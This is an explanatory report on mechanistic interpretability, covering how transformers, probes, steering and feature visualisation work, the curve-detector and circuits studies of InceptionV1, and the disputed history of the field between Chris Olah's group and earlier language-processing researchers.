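# Mechanistic interpretability: its methods, its founders, and whether understanding AI models is a public good

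## What it means to understand a neural network from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial-intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts that cause its behaviour. A neural network is a computer program made up mostly of numbers, often billions, that an automatic training procedure has set. ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, but doing so explains almost nothing about how the network works. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this difficulty to how people build these systems: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

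### From input to output

A network works only on numbers, so an image enters it as brightness values and a text as numerical codes. These numbers pass through a series of layers. The simplest kind of layer consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. With this function, a neuron with the weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 outputs 2, because 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If the inputs are 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so the neuron outputs 0.

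The weights are the numbers that the network learns in training and keeps fixed in use. The outputs are activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes an input, and they change with the input. The small function at the end is essential because without it, any stack of layers would amount to a single round of multiplying and adding.

Training, rather than an engineer, sets the weights of a neural network. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers and a measurable goal, which for a language model is usually to predict the next piece of a text. The weights start out random. The training program runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it. It makes those changes and moves on to the next examples, over an enormous body of text. This procedure doesn't specify how the network should solve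 the task. It keeps weights that reduce the error, whether or not the resulting method resembles anything a person would do.

Neural networks often solve tasks in ways their designers did not expect. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) collect examples from other people's experiments in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Image models tend to recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and can identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network trained on modular addition (sums on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2) learned a method based on the Fourier transform, a mathematical technique that rewrites quantities as combinations of waves. Researchers worked out the method only afterwards. The fish example also shows why good test results are not enough to establish how a model works, since a model that detects fingers would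 score well on a test made up of anglers' photographs.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a look-up table to replace each token with a vector, or list of numbers. Every layer then reads from and adds to the vector at each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions (numbers in the list) in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

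Because the layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, its final state is a sum. In a transformer with two layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, the sum looks like this:

final vector = token vector + attention 1 + feed-forward 1 + attention 2 + feed-forward 2

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 96 such layers, so the sum at each position has 193 terms. Because the terms are added together, researchers can ask how much each one contributed to the output. However, the formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a given input, this step can be treated approximately as a reweighting of the terms. Each term also depends on the ones before it, so removing one changes those that follow.

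Elhage and colleagues show what a transformer's layers contribute by first considering a transformer with none. Its output at each position can depend only on the token at that position, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". That is not enough to complete "The capital of France is", because the last token is "is" and the model needs information from "France", one position earlier.

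An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. At each position, it computes a score for that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses them to blend information from those positions into the residual stream at the current position. One set of weights determines where the head takes information from, and a separate set determines what information it takes and how it adds this at the destination. Each layer runs many heads in parallel, and a single head often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions.

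The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It consists of neurons like the one above, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve facts. In the example, a researcher would start by looking in the feed-forward layers for the link between France and Paris, and in the attention heads for whatever carries the result to the end of the sentence, though either could turn out to be elsewhere.

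A last set of weights turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts these scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

### Directions, probes and steering

Interpretability researchers spend much of their time trying to find where in its intermediate vectors a network represents a given property of the input, which they call a feature. Their usual working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors.

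Suppose a model's activation vector had only three entries, and French text raised the first and third in the proportion three to four while leaving the second unchanged. If the entries are treated as the coordinates of a point, French text moves that point in the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). That direction represents "this text is French". No single entry represents the property on its own, so someone who inspected the entries one by one might miss it.

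A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects texts labelled French or not French, records the activations for each, and fits the arrow and threshold that best separate the two groups. The probe then takes the dot product of the arrow and a text's activations by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the arrow is (0.6, 0, 0.8), activations of (2, 5, 1) give 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and activations of (−1, 5, 0.5) give −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2. With a threshold of 1, the probe labels the first text French and the second not French.

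Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Five times the direction is (3, 0, 4). Adding this to the activations of the second text gives (2, 5, 4.5), and their dot product with the direction rises from −0.2 to 4.8. The later layers then continue from the altered activations. If the model now answers in French, the direction influences what it writes.

The probe alone could not have established that. It shows that the information is present in the activations, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Because it has thousands of dimensions to fit, a probe can also fit an accidental pattern in the labelled texts. They therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses that other experiments can test.

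Steering is such an experiment, but it is easy to conclude too much from a successful one. Barez and colleagues use the example of refusal, where researchers found a direction that moves a chat model towards or away from declining a request. This does not show that the direction is the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one, because other layers may contain structures that nobody has found.

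Both techniques rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that some features (the weak version) or all features (the strong version) are directions in the network's activation space. The many successes of probes and steering support the weak version, but the strong version has counterexamples, including features that interact in nonlinear ways or spread over several interacting regions of the space. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right. Another difficulty is that networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

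### What would count as understanding

Reading and pushing a few directions in a network is a long way from understanding it, and researchers have had to decide what "understanding" should mean. Sharkey and colleagues wrote a review that gathers the views of researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups. They define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one.

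The "or" in that definition allows two different standards. Predicting what a large model will do on any input is extremely hard, but reaching some practical goal can be quite easy. A researcher who changes a chatbot's tone with a single steering direction has arguably met the second standard while knowing very little about the rest of the model. Two people can therefore both say they understand a model under this definition and mean very different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that the techniques should explain behaviour succinctly, by reference to internal representations and computations. That rules out a printout of all the weights, which is complete and exact but doesn't help anyone understand the model. There is little agreement on the details beyond this, and according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the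 field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

Researchers agree more on procedure. They call it "reverse engineering", a term borrowed from people who take apart an engine or a piece of software to find out how it works. Sharkey and colleagues divide the job into decomposition, description and validation.

Decomposition means breaking the network into parts that are worth studying separately. The parts that engineers built in are poor units for this purpose. Single neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and whole layers are too coarse. Much of the field's technical work is therefore a search for better units, and directions are the leading candidate.

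Description means proposing what activates a part of the network and how its activity affects the rest. The most common method is to collect the inputs that activate the part most strongly and look for what they have in common. This method is surprisingly easy to get wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, in which people interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

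Researchers validate a proposed description by checking whether it makes good predictions. In the invented example, if the direction represents French text, its reading should be high for a French recipe and low for an English article about Paris. If the article also scores high, the direction may represent France rather than the French language, and the researcher has to revise the description or divide the network differently. Harder tests include running a method on a small network whose algorithm is already known, or replacing part of a network with a hand-made substitute to see whether the network still works. The hardest test is to beat other methods at a real engineering task, which interpretability tools had not done consistently when the review appeared in January 2025. According to the review, researchers in the field have too often presented hypotheses as conclusions.

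When several parts work together on one task, researchers call the parts and their connections a circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding the circuit from explaining the algorithm it carries out. The distinction matters because a published circuit may be only a list of the important components, with no account of what they compute.

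### Other questions one can ask of a model

Plenty of research on explaining AI systems does none of this, because it addresses a different question. The fish classifier illustrates the difference.

Saliency methods are used to show which parts of an input mattered to the model's output, such as why it labelled one particular photograph "fish". They typically calculate how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel and display the result as a heat map. For this classifier, the map might well highlight the fingers, which would be useful to know, but it would not show how the network represents fingers or what the later layers do with them. The maps can also mislead, as tests in 2018 showed that some saliency methods give results that do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain.

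An engineer who has not yet built the classifier can try to make it readable by design. Decision trees are an old example. A more recent one is the concept bottleneck model, which must base its answer on a list of concepts that people chose beforehand, here perhaps fins, scales and gills. Fingers are not on the list, so the model should be less able to rely on them. However, accuracy suffers when the list omits something the task requires, and the model cannot reveal any concept its designers had not thought of.

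Mechanistic researchers study the trained classifier as it is to learn how it recognises fish in general. An answer would identify the features involved, including fingers, and the connections through which they raise the score for "fish" across thousands of photographs. Sharkey and colleagues say this interest in whole classes of problems distinguishes the field. They link it to the idea that a network can handle new cases because it reuses the same internal computation for many of them. If so, one explanation could cover many decisions, including some that nobody has tested.

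### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The boundaries are less clear in practice, partly because people use "mechanistic" in different ways. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes two technical senses and two cultural ones. The differences show in a hypothetical case where a specialist in language processing trained an ordinary probe in 2017 to find out whether a translation model's activations encode grammar, and did no further analysis.

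In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research discovers the causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through a network's intermediate representations. The 2017 probe does not qualify because it establishes only a correlation. In the broad technical sense, mechanistic research is any research that describes a model's internals, which includes the probe. In the narrow cultural sense, it is any work, whatever its methods, from the community that grew up around the term. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term to distinguish his work from saliency methods, and many members of the community came to the subject because they worried about the dangers of AI. The 2017 specialist did not belong to this community, so the probe does not qualify in this sense. In the broad cultural sense, the term covers all interpretability research, including saliency maps.

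Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, one that requires an explanation to follow the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that this definition would exclude most of the field's early work, including some of its best-known results.

From here on, this report uses "mechanistic interpretability" in its narrow technical sense, to mean research that looks inside a network for the parts that cause its behaviour and tests the causal claim by intervening on them. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction. They count a probe as mechanistic only once someone has used the direction it found to change what the model does. Until then, they count it as a description of what the activations contain.

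## Neurons and circuits in image models, 2014 to 2021

In the mid-2010s, most people who worked with neural networks regarded them as black boxes. If a classifier labelled a photograph "junco", a small bird, the usual way to explain the decision was a saliency map of the important pixels. The simplest kind is the gradient map:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image, S is the model's score for "junco", and ∂S/∂x is the score's sensitivity to each pixel. Researchers proposed many refinements of this formula, often because the resulting maps looked better.

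In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that a map can look convincing even if it depends little on what the model has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and recalculated the maps at each stage. A map that depends on the learned weights should change as they disappear. Gradient maps did change. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while calculating the gradient, gave almost the same picture for the randomised network as for the trained one. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. With Integrated Gradients, another popular method, the outline of the junco stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values no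 longer matched the original map.

In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. With some methods, the map for a handwritten zero still traced the digit, so an analyst could have mistaken it for a real explanation. Researchers still run such checks on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

Even a map that passes does not explain how the network recognises a junco. To find that out, researchers had to look at the neurons, and there were early signs that this could work. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) mentions a neuron that responded to table lamps in a network trained to classify places.

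### Generating an image that activates a neuron

Most of the work on neurons studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. It is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A neuron that responds to vertical edges therefore has a copy at each position. Researchers call the set of copies a channel, though they often refer to it as one neuron.

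Feature visualisation produces an image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and Google's DeepDream images made it popular in 2015. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, then compared the available techniques and worked out settings that gave clear pictures for the neurons of InceptionV1. The goal can be written as:

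x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

In this formula, a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Starting with an image of random noise, the program runs the network on the image, calculates how each pixel affects the activation, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It then repeats this step on the new image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert repeated it 2,560 times.

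The choice of a(x) determines what the picture shows. To study a channel, researchers add up its activations at all positions. DeepDream instead adds up the squares of all the activations in a layer, which exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to.

Without constraints, the procedure produces mostly noise, in fine, repetitive patterns that activate the neuron strongly but hardly ever occur in photographs. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses these patterns, but it also suppresses real edges. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relied mainly on two other constraints. Before each step, their program randomly moved the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and resized it by up to 5%, so that only patterns that still activated the neuron after these changes could build up. It also represented the image as a sum of waves and adjusted the waves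 instead of the pixels, which slowed the growth of fine patterns.

The pictures showed that early layers detect edges, and later ones detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects, as Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) summarised. In March 2018 Google released the code as a free library, Lucid, which Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced alongside *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

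Generating images that activate a neuron, rather than collecting photographs that do, can separate what causes the activation from what accompanies the cause. Photographs of dogs contain snouts, fur and eyes together, so they can't show which of these a neuron responds to. Everything in a generated image is there because it raised the activation.

A generated image may show only part of what a neuron responds to. For one neuron in InceptionV1, the image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images for the neuron, rewarding the program for making them differ. Some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. It even responded to a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details.

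A more basic criticism, made in Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, is that researchers adjusted the constraints until people could read the pictures, and so removed fine patterns that the neurons do respond to. This seems fair, because a visualisation is good evidence that a pattern activates a neuron, but weak evidence that nothing else does.

The method also works on combinations of neurons. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced an image of a black-and-white mosaic. Activation atlases extend this to many combinations at once and arrange the pictures in a map of some of the features a network can represent.

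### Scoring neurons against labelled concepts

Someone still has to look at each visualisation and decide what it shows. Bau and colleagues wanted a score that a computer could calculate. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, their program marks the image regions where its activation is in the top 0.5% of all its values. It then compares the marked region with the region that people labelled, using a ratio called intersection over union:

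IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them

If a neuron marks 100 pixels, people labelled 300 pixels "lamp", and 80 pixels are in both groups, the score is 80 ÷ 320 = 0.25. The program adds up these counts over the whole collection before dividing. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

Bau and colleagues used the score to test whether single neurons are more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons. According to an influential result from 2013, the mixtures are just as meaningful. They replaced the 256 neurons in one late layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, with 256 random mixtures of those neurons. This is a rotation, so it loses no information and a later layer could undo it exactly, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. Training had apparently aligned many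 concepts with individual neurons, although the network would classify images just as well without this alignment. In Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's experience, random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than single neurons.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the best examples in the study scored only about 0.3, and that few neurons exceeded 0.04 in the network with the most detectors. The scores are low partly because a neuron marks only about 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, even a perfect detector scores only about 0.1. Still, the 0.04 threshold is lenient, because two regions of 100 pixels each would pass with only eight pixels in common.

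The same critique's more serious objection is that overlap, like a successful probe, does not show what a neuron does in the network. To find out, researchers would have to remove the neuron and observe the result. *CoSy* (2024) adds that the method can find only concepts in the labelled collection and assigns only one to each neuron, so a neuron with two unrelated meanings would appear to have one.

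### Ten neurons that detect curves

By 2020 researchers had plenty of pictures and scores, but no agreement on whether neurons really had meanings. Some believed that image networks recognised little more than texture. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to settle the matter by studying one network in great detail, as a biologist might study an organism. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

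1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and often to single neurons, and people can understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. They called this universality.

Their main evidence for the first claim came from curve detectors, a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines, each at a different angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined ten of them, and one neuron, 3b:379, in particular. The team offered seven lines of evidence:

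1. **Feature visualisation:** The generated images always showed curves, even when the researchers rewarded variety.
2. **Photographs:** Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The images that activated it most strongly were reliably curves at the expected angle.
3. **Drawn images:** Simple drawings of curves raised the activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and straight lines and sharp corners had much weaker effects.
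4. **Rotation:** When the researchers gradually rotated an image, one curve detector stopped responding and the next one started.
5. **Construction:** The weights leading into the neurons form a recognisable method for detecting curves.
6. **Use:** Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to recognise circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
7. **Reconstruction:** The researchers set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

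The second test is not clear-cut. Strong activations are rare, and many weak ones occurred on images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of the neuron's total activation across the dataset. The team attributes much of the rest to faint curves that he missed, and they found such curves in many of the images by analysing which earlier neurons had caused the activation. They could not rule out that the neuron has a rare second function, and they found that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift its activation by several standard deviations.

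Anyone might also have expected to find curves. High-low frequency detectors are a better test of whether the method can discover something new, because nobody on the team had predicted them. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps the network find the boundary between an object and a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* applied much the same tests to them.

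Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They argue that the basic function of a neuron family is usually visible at a glance and that only a full investigation is slow. Olah estimated in slides for *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". He also wrote that no one completely understood any non-trivial network.

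### From wheels and windows to a car

The second claim was more ambitious, because it required researchers to explain the weights between neurons. In the curve circuit, a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. When both detect the same angle, the positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later neuron responds most when early detectors find short pieces of curve all along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite angle connect to the later neuron through negative weights, which suppress it.

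The car circuit is similar but combines larger parts. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by combining window, car-body and wheel detectors from the layer before. The weights depend on position, so the neuron responds to windows near the top of its field of view and wheels near the bottom.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that window detections have a weight of 2 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half, wheel detections have the reverse, and car-body detections have a weight of 1 everywhere. An upright car with activations of 3 for windows at the top, 3 for wheels at the bottom and 2 for the body gives 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14. An upside-down car has the same parts in the wrong places and gives 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. The weights thus roughly describe how a car's parts are arranged as well as which parts it has.

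A plausible explanation of a network's weights may still be wrong, so the team tested their circuits by changing them. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The two pathways suppress each other, and a later neuron combines them to detect heads facing either way. When the team removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right, as the circuit implied it would.

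Their other test, in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), was to build the curve detectors by hand. Olah wrote a short program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in his Alignment Newsletter that Olah set around 50,000 weights without looking at the original network. The hand-built neurons approximated the originals on drawn curves of many sizes and angles, but colours and textures confused them, unlike the originals. The explanation therefore captured the core of how the curve detectors work but missed something the real network does.

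Later studies made circuits easier to find. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) produces circuit diagrams automatically by deleting connections that matter little to a chosen feature. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* tested how well small circuits could replace the full network in recognising a category. The median circuit needed 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score, which supports the view that a small part of the network does much of the computation for one category.

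In the same study, however, circuits with about 13% of the network's connections often scored well above the full network, with a median of 188% of its score. The researchers suspect that the full network contains competing pathways that hold each other back. If so, a circuit that looks complete on its own can behave differently inside the network. Some pairs of categories shared over 99% of their circuitry and others less than 1%, so researchers can't assume that each category has its own separate part of the network.

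### The neuron that responds to cats and cars

In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found a neuron, number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, for which their generated images showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* describes it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The visualisations show whiskers and furry legs in some places and shiny car fronts in others, with no shared shape between them. This suggests that the neuron is not responding to a likeness between cats and cars, such as headlights that resemble eyes. Olah and colleagues called neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

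Polysemantic neurons threatened the programme because researchers read circuits by first identifying what each neuron detects. Olah compares this to working out what the variables in a computer program stand for. A weight between a wheel detector and a car detector has a clear meaning, but a weight between the cat-and-car neuron and a neuron in the next layer could concern cats, cars or both. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the same weight covers 25 possible pairings. If most neurons in a network were like this, nobody could read an algorithm from its weights. Olah listed how common such neurons are as an open question.

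The car circuit offered a clue to how neurons come to respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects only cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had therefore learned to mix a feature it had already isolated. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place. This supported the first claim, that features correspond to directions, which can span several neurons, but researchers still had no reliable way to find those directions.

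The curve detectors, the family the team knew best, had the same problem. They leave two large gaps in the range of angles, where no neuron in the family responds strongly. Cammarata and colleagues suggested that neurons that respond to curves at two different angles help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, a later tool for finding features spread across neurons, and found curve detectors there that months of work on individual neurons had missed.

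### Do different networks learn the same features?

Olah and colleagues were least confident about universality, and described their evidence for it as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Curve detectors also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of the object-centred ImageNet. Olah later made a much stronger claim in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, saying that different networks learn the same circuits and "literally" the same weights.

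The published evidence is too narrow to support that claim. All four networks are convolutional image classifiers, and the shared features come from their early layers, where simple shapes are useful for almost any visual task. High correlations between neurons in different networks would not be enough either, because a neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies will often respond to the same photographs. According to *Zoom In*, a proper test would require researchers to identify the same features over several layers of several models, then show that similar weights connect them. Shah, who admired the rest of the work, called universality the most speculative of the three claims and saw no direct support for it.

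*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* reports that units in an image classifier respond to shapes similarly to neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex. This makes it more plausible that visual systems, whether biological or artificial, commonly use simple shape features, but it does not show that the circuits producing those responses are similar.

The missing curve detectors also show how a comparison between networks could overlook a feature they share. One network might have a single neuron for a certain curve, while another spreads the same feature over several neurons. A researcher who compared them neuron by neuron would wrongly conclude that the second network lacked the feature. Tests of universality therefore depend on a good method for finding features, which the field did not have in 2020.

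Olah also noted an apparent exception in his slides from that year. Some models trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack the kind of meaningful features he had found in image classifiers, and he listed the reason as an open question. It is safest to claim only that networks trained to classify photographs tend to develop some of the same simple visual features.

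## Who founded the field

A small group around Chris Olah did most of the work on InceptionV1, and Olah is usually credited with founding mechanistic interpretability. He certainly named the field, but researchers disagree about whether he founded it, because specialists in language processing had been looking inside neural networks for about five years when his group turned to language models in 2021, and they already used some of the same methods.

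### From Google to Anthropic

Olah was born in Canada in the early 1990s and has no university degree. He studied mathematics at the University of Toronto for a year, then left to support a friend accused of terrorism. In 2012 he received a Thiel Fellowship, a grant for young people who pursue their own projects instead of a degree. He joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, as an intern in 2015. He worked on DeepDream that year and later became a research scientist. In 2018 he moved to OpenAI to lead its interpretability team. He left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

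His collaborators changed over time. At Google, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert wrote the 2017 study of feature visualisation with him, and Shan Carter led the work on activation atlases, a joint project of Google and OpenAI. At OpenAI, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh were the first two names on the curve detector studies. At Anthropic, Nelson Elhage led the 2021 paper that set out a mathematical framework for transformers, with Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson among his co-authors. Olsson then led a 2022 report on induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text.

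In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that the founders made this research central to the new company and applied it to language models. He describes Olah as one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme for understanding every part of a network. Amodei is not a neutral source, and he admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his account.

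### A name aimed at saliency maps

Olah first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles on InceptionV1 that his OpenAI team published between March 2020 and April 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the choice by noting that machine learning was then mostly about image classification, and interpretability mostly about saliency maps. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any of the main language-processing ones. Olah wanted a name that set circuits apart from saliency maps, which researchers increasingly distrusted.

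The name "mechanistic interpretability" distinguished the group's work from that of others who studied images. It did so less clearly after the group moved to language, where researchers already studied neurons, attention and the geometry of activations. Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition in 2021, comparing the work to reverse-engineering a computer program. That comparison does not distinguish their aims from those of earlier researchers who had tried to find out how language models represent grammar.

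### What Distill did, and why it stopped

The group published its studies of image models mainly in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah co-founded. According to the encyclopedia article *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research launched it in March 2017, with Carter, Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan as editors-in-chief. Its articles could include interactive diagrams and code that readers could run in a browser. This suited a subject whose evidence was largely pictures, because sceptical readers could generate new ones instead of relying on those in the article.

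In a review of its first year, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, although the journal had published only 12 papers. Few researchers could both do the science and design the graphics, so volunteer editors spent 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article.

That arrangement burnt out the editors. In July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year pause, which has never ended, in a statement that Olah drafted with Cammarata and two others. The editors had found it hard to coach authors for weeks and then decide whether to reject them. They also wrote many of the articles themselves, which some critics saw as self-promotion. Above all, they had stopped believing in the journal's purpose of winning academic recognition for unusual formats. They concluded that open-minded institutions accepted good work wherever it appeared, and that conservative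 ones remained unconvinced.

The editors advised most authors to publish their work themselves, and Olah's group did so. In December 2021 it started the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for Anthropic's interpretability research. The editors had noted in their farewell statement that peer review can push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism. By publishing its own work, Olah's group gave up that pressure just as it entered a subject that already had an established community.

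### The older line in language research

That community grew out of natural language processing (NLP). From 2016, its members published probing studies that tested whether a network's activations encoded grammar. In 2017, Yonatan Belinkov, then a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues used probes to study what translation models had learned about word structure and parts of speech. Other researchers looked for individual neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax, and many checked their findings by intervening on the neurons.

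In November 2018 Tal Linzen, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi held the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on what happens inside language-processing networks. It immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for the subject. Belinkov joined the organisers in 2019, and ACL's main conference added a track for such work in 2020. By then NLP researchers had also faced a scandal like the one over saliency maps, because some probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

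Two lines of work from 2020 meet the narrow definition of "mechanistic" because they were causal. Jesse Vig and colleagues, including Belinkov, applied causal mediation analysis to language models. It measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen component. Nanda describes the basic experiment in an interview with Robert Wiblin. A researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays and, separately, which sport Babe Ruth plays. The researcher then repeats the Ruth run but replaces the activations in one part of the model with those from the Jordan run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the information that decides the answer. Researchers now call this method activation patching.

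Atticus Geiger and colleagues used similar swaps to test complete explanations, an approach they developed into a theory called causal abstraction. An explanation passes if intervening on one of its steps has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network. Suppose a researcher believes that a network adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. The intermediate sum would be 3 for 1 + 2 + 3 and 9 for 4 + 5 + 6. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold the 9 into the run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the explanation is correct, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. The explanation fails this test if the network never uses those activations, whereas a probe could still find the sum in them.

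David Bau has worked in both communities. He led the 2017 study that scored how well neurons in image models matched labelled concepts, and his group later worked with Belinkov on ROME, a 2022 method for locating and editing facts in a language model.

### Who should have cited whom

For several years the two communities had little contact. Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose history reflects their own NLP background, report that many of the newcomers had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. They often came because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would help others build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers therefore did not know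 that a second community was forming around their subject.

The quarrel became public when the newcomers started to publish at academic conferences. The MIT researcher Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov called a paper on reading and controlling models' representations important, but complained that it ignored about five years of relevant research, including direct precedents. Others made similar complaints, mostly on social media. These short posts show that people were irritated, but they are poor evidence of who did what first, so the charge has to be checked against particular cases.

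Activation patching is the clearest example. In his popular 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited the technique to that year's ROME paper, although Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to Vig's and Geiger's 2020 papers. Nanda also counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability in the guide, but not ROME, which relies on it. By 2025 he had changed his mind, and told Wiblin that ROME was one of the earlier really good papers in mechanistic interpretability of language models.

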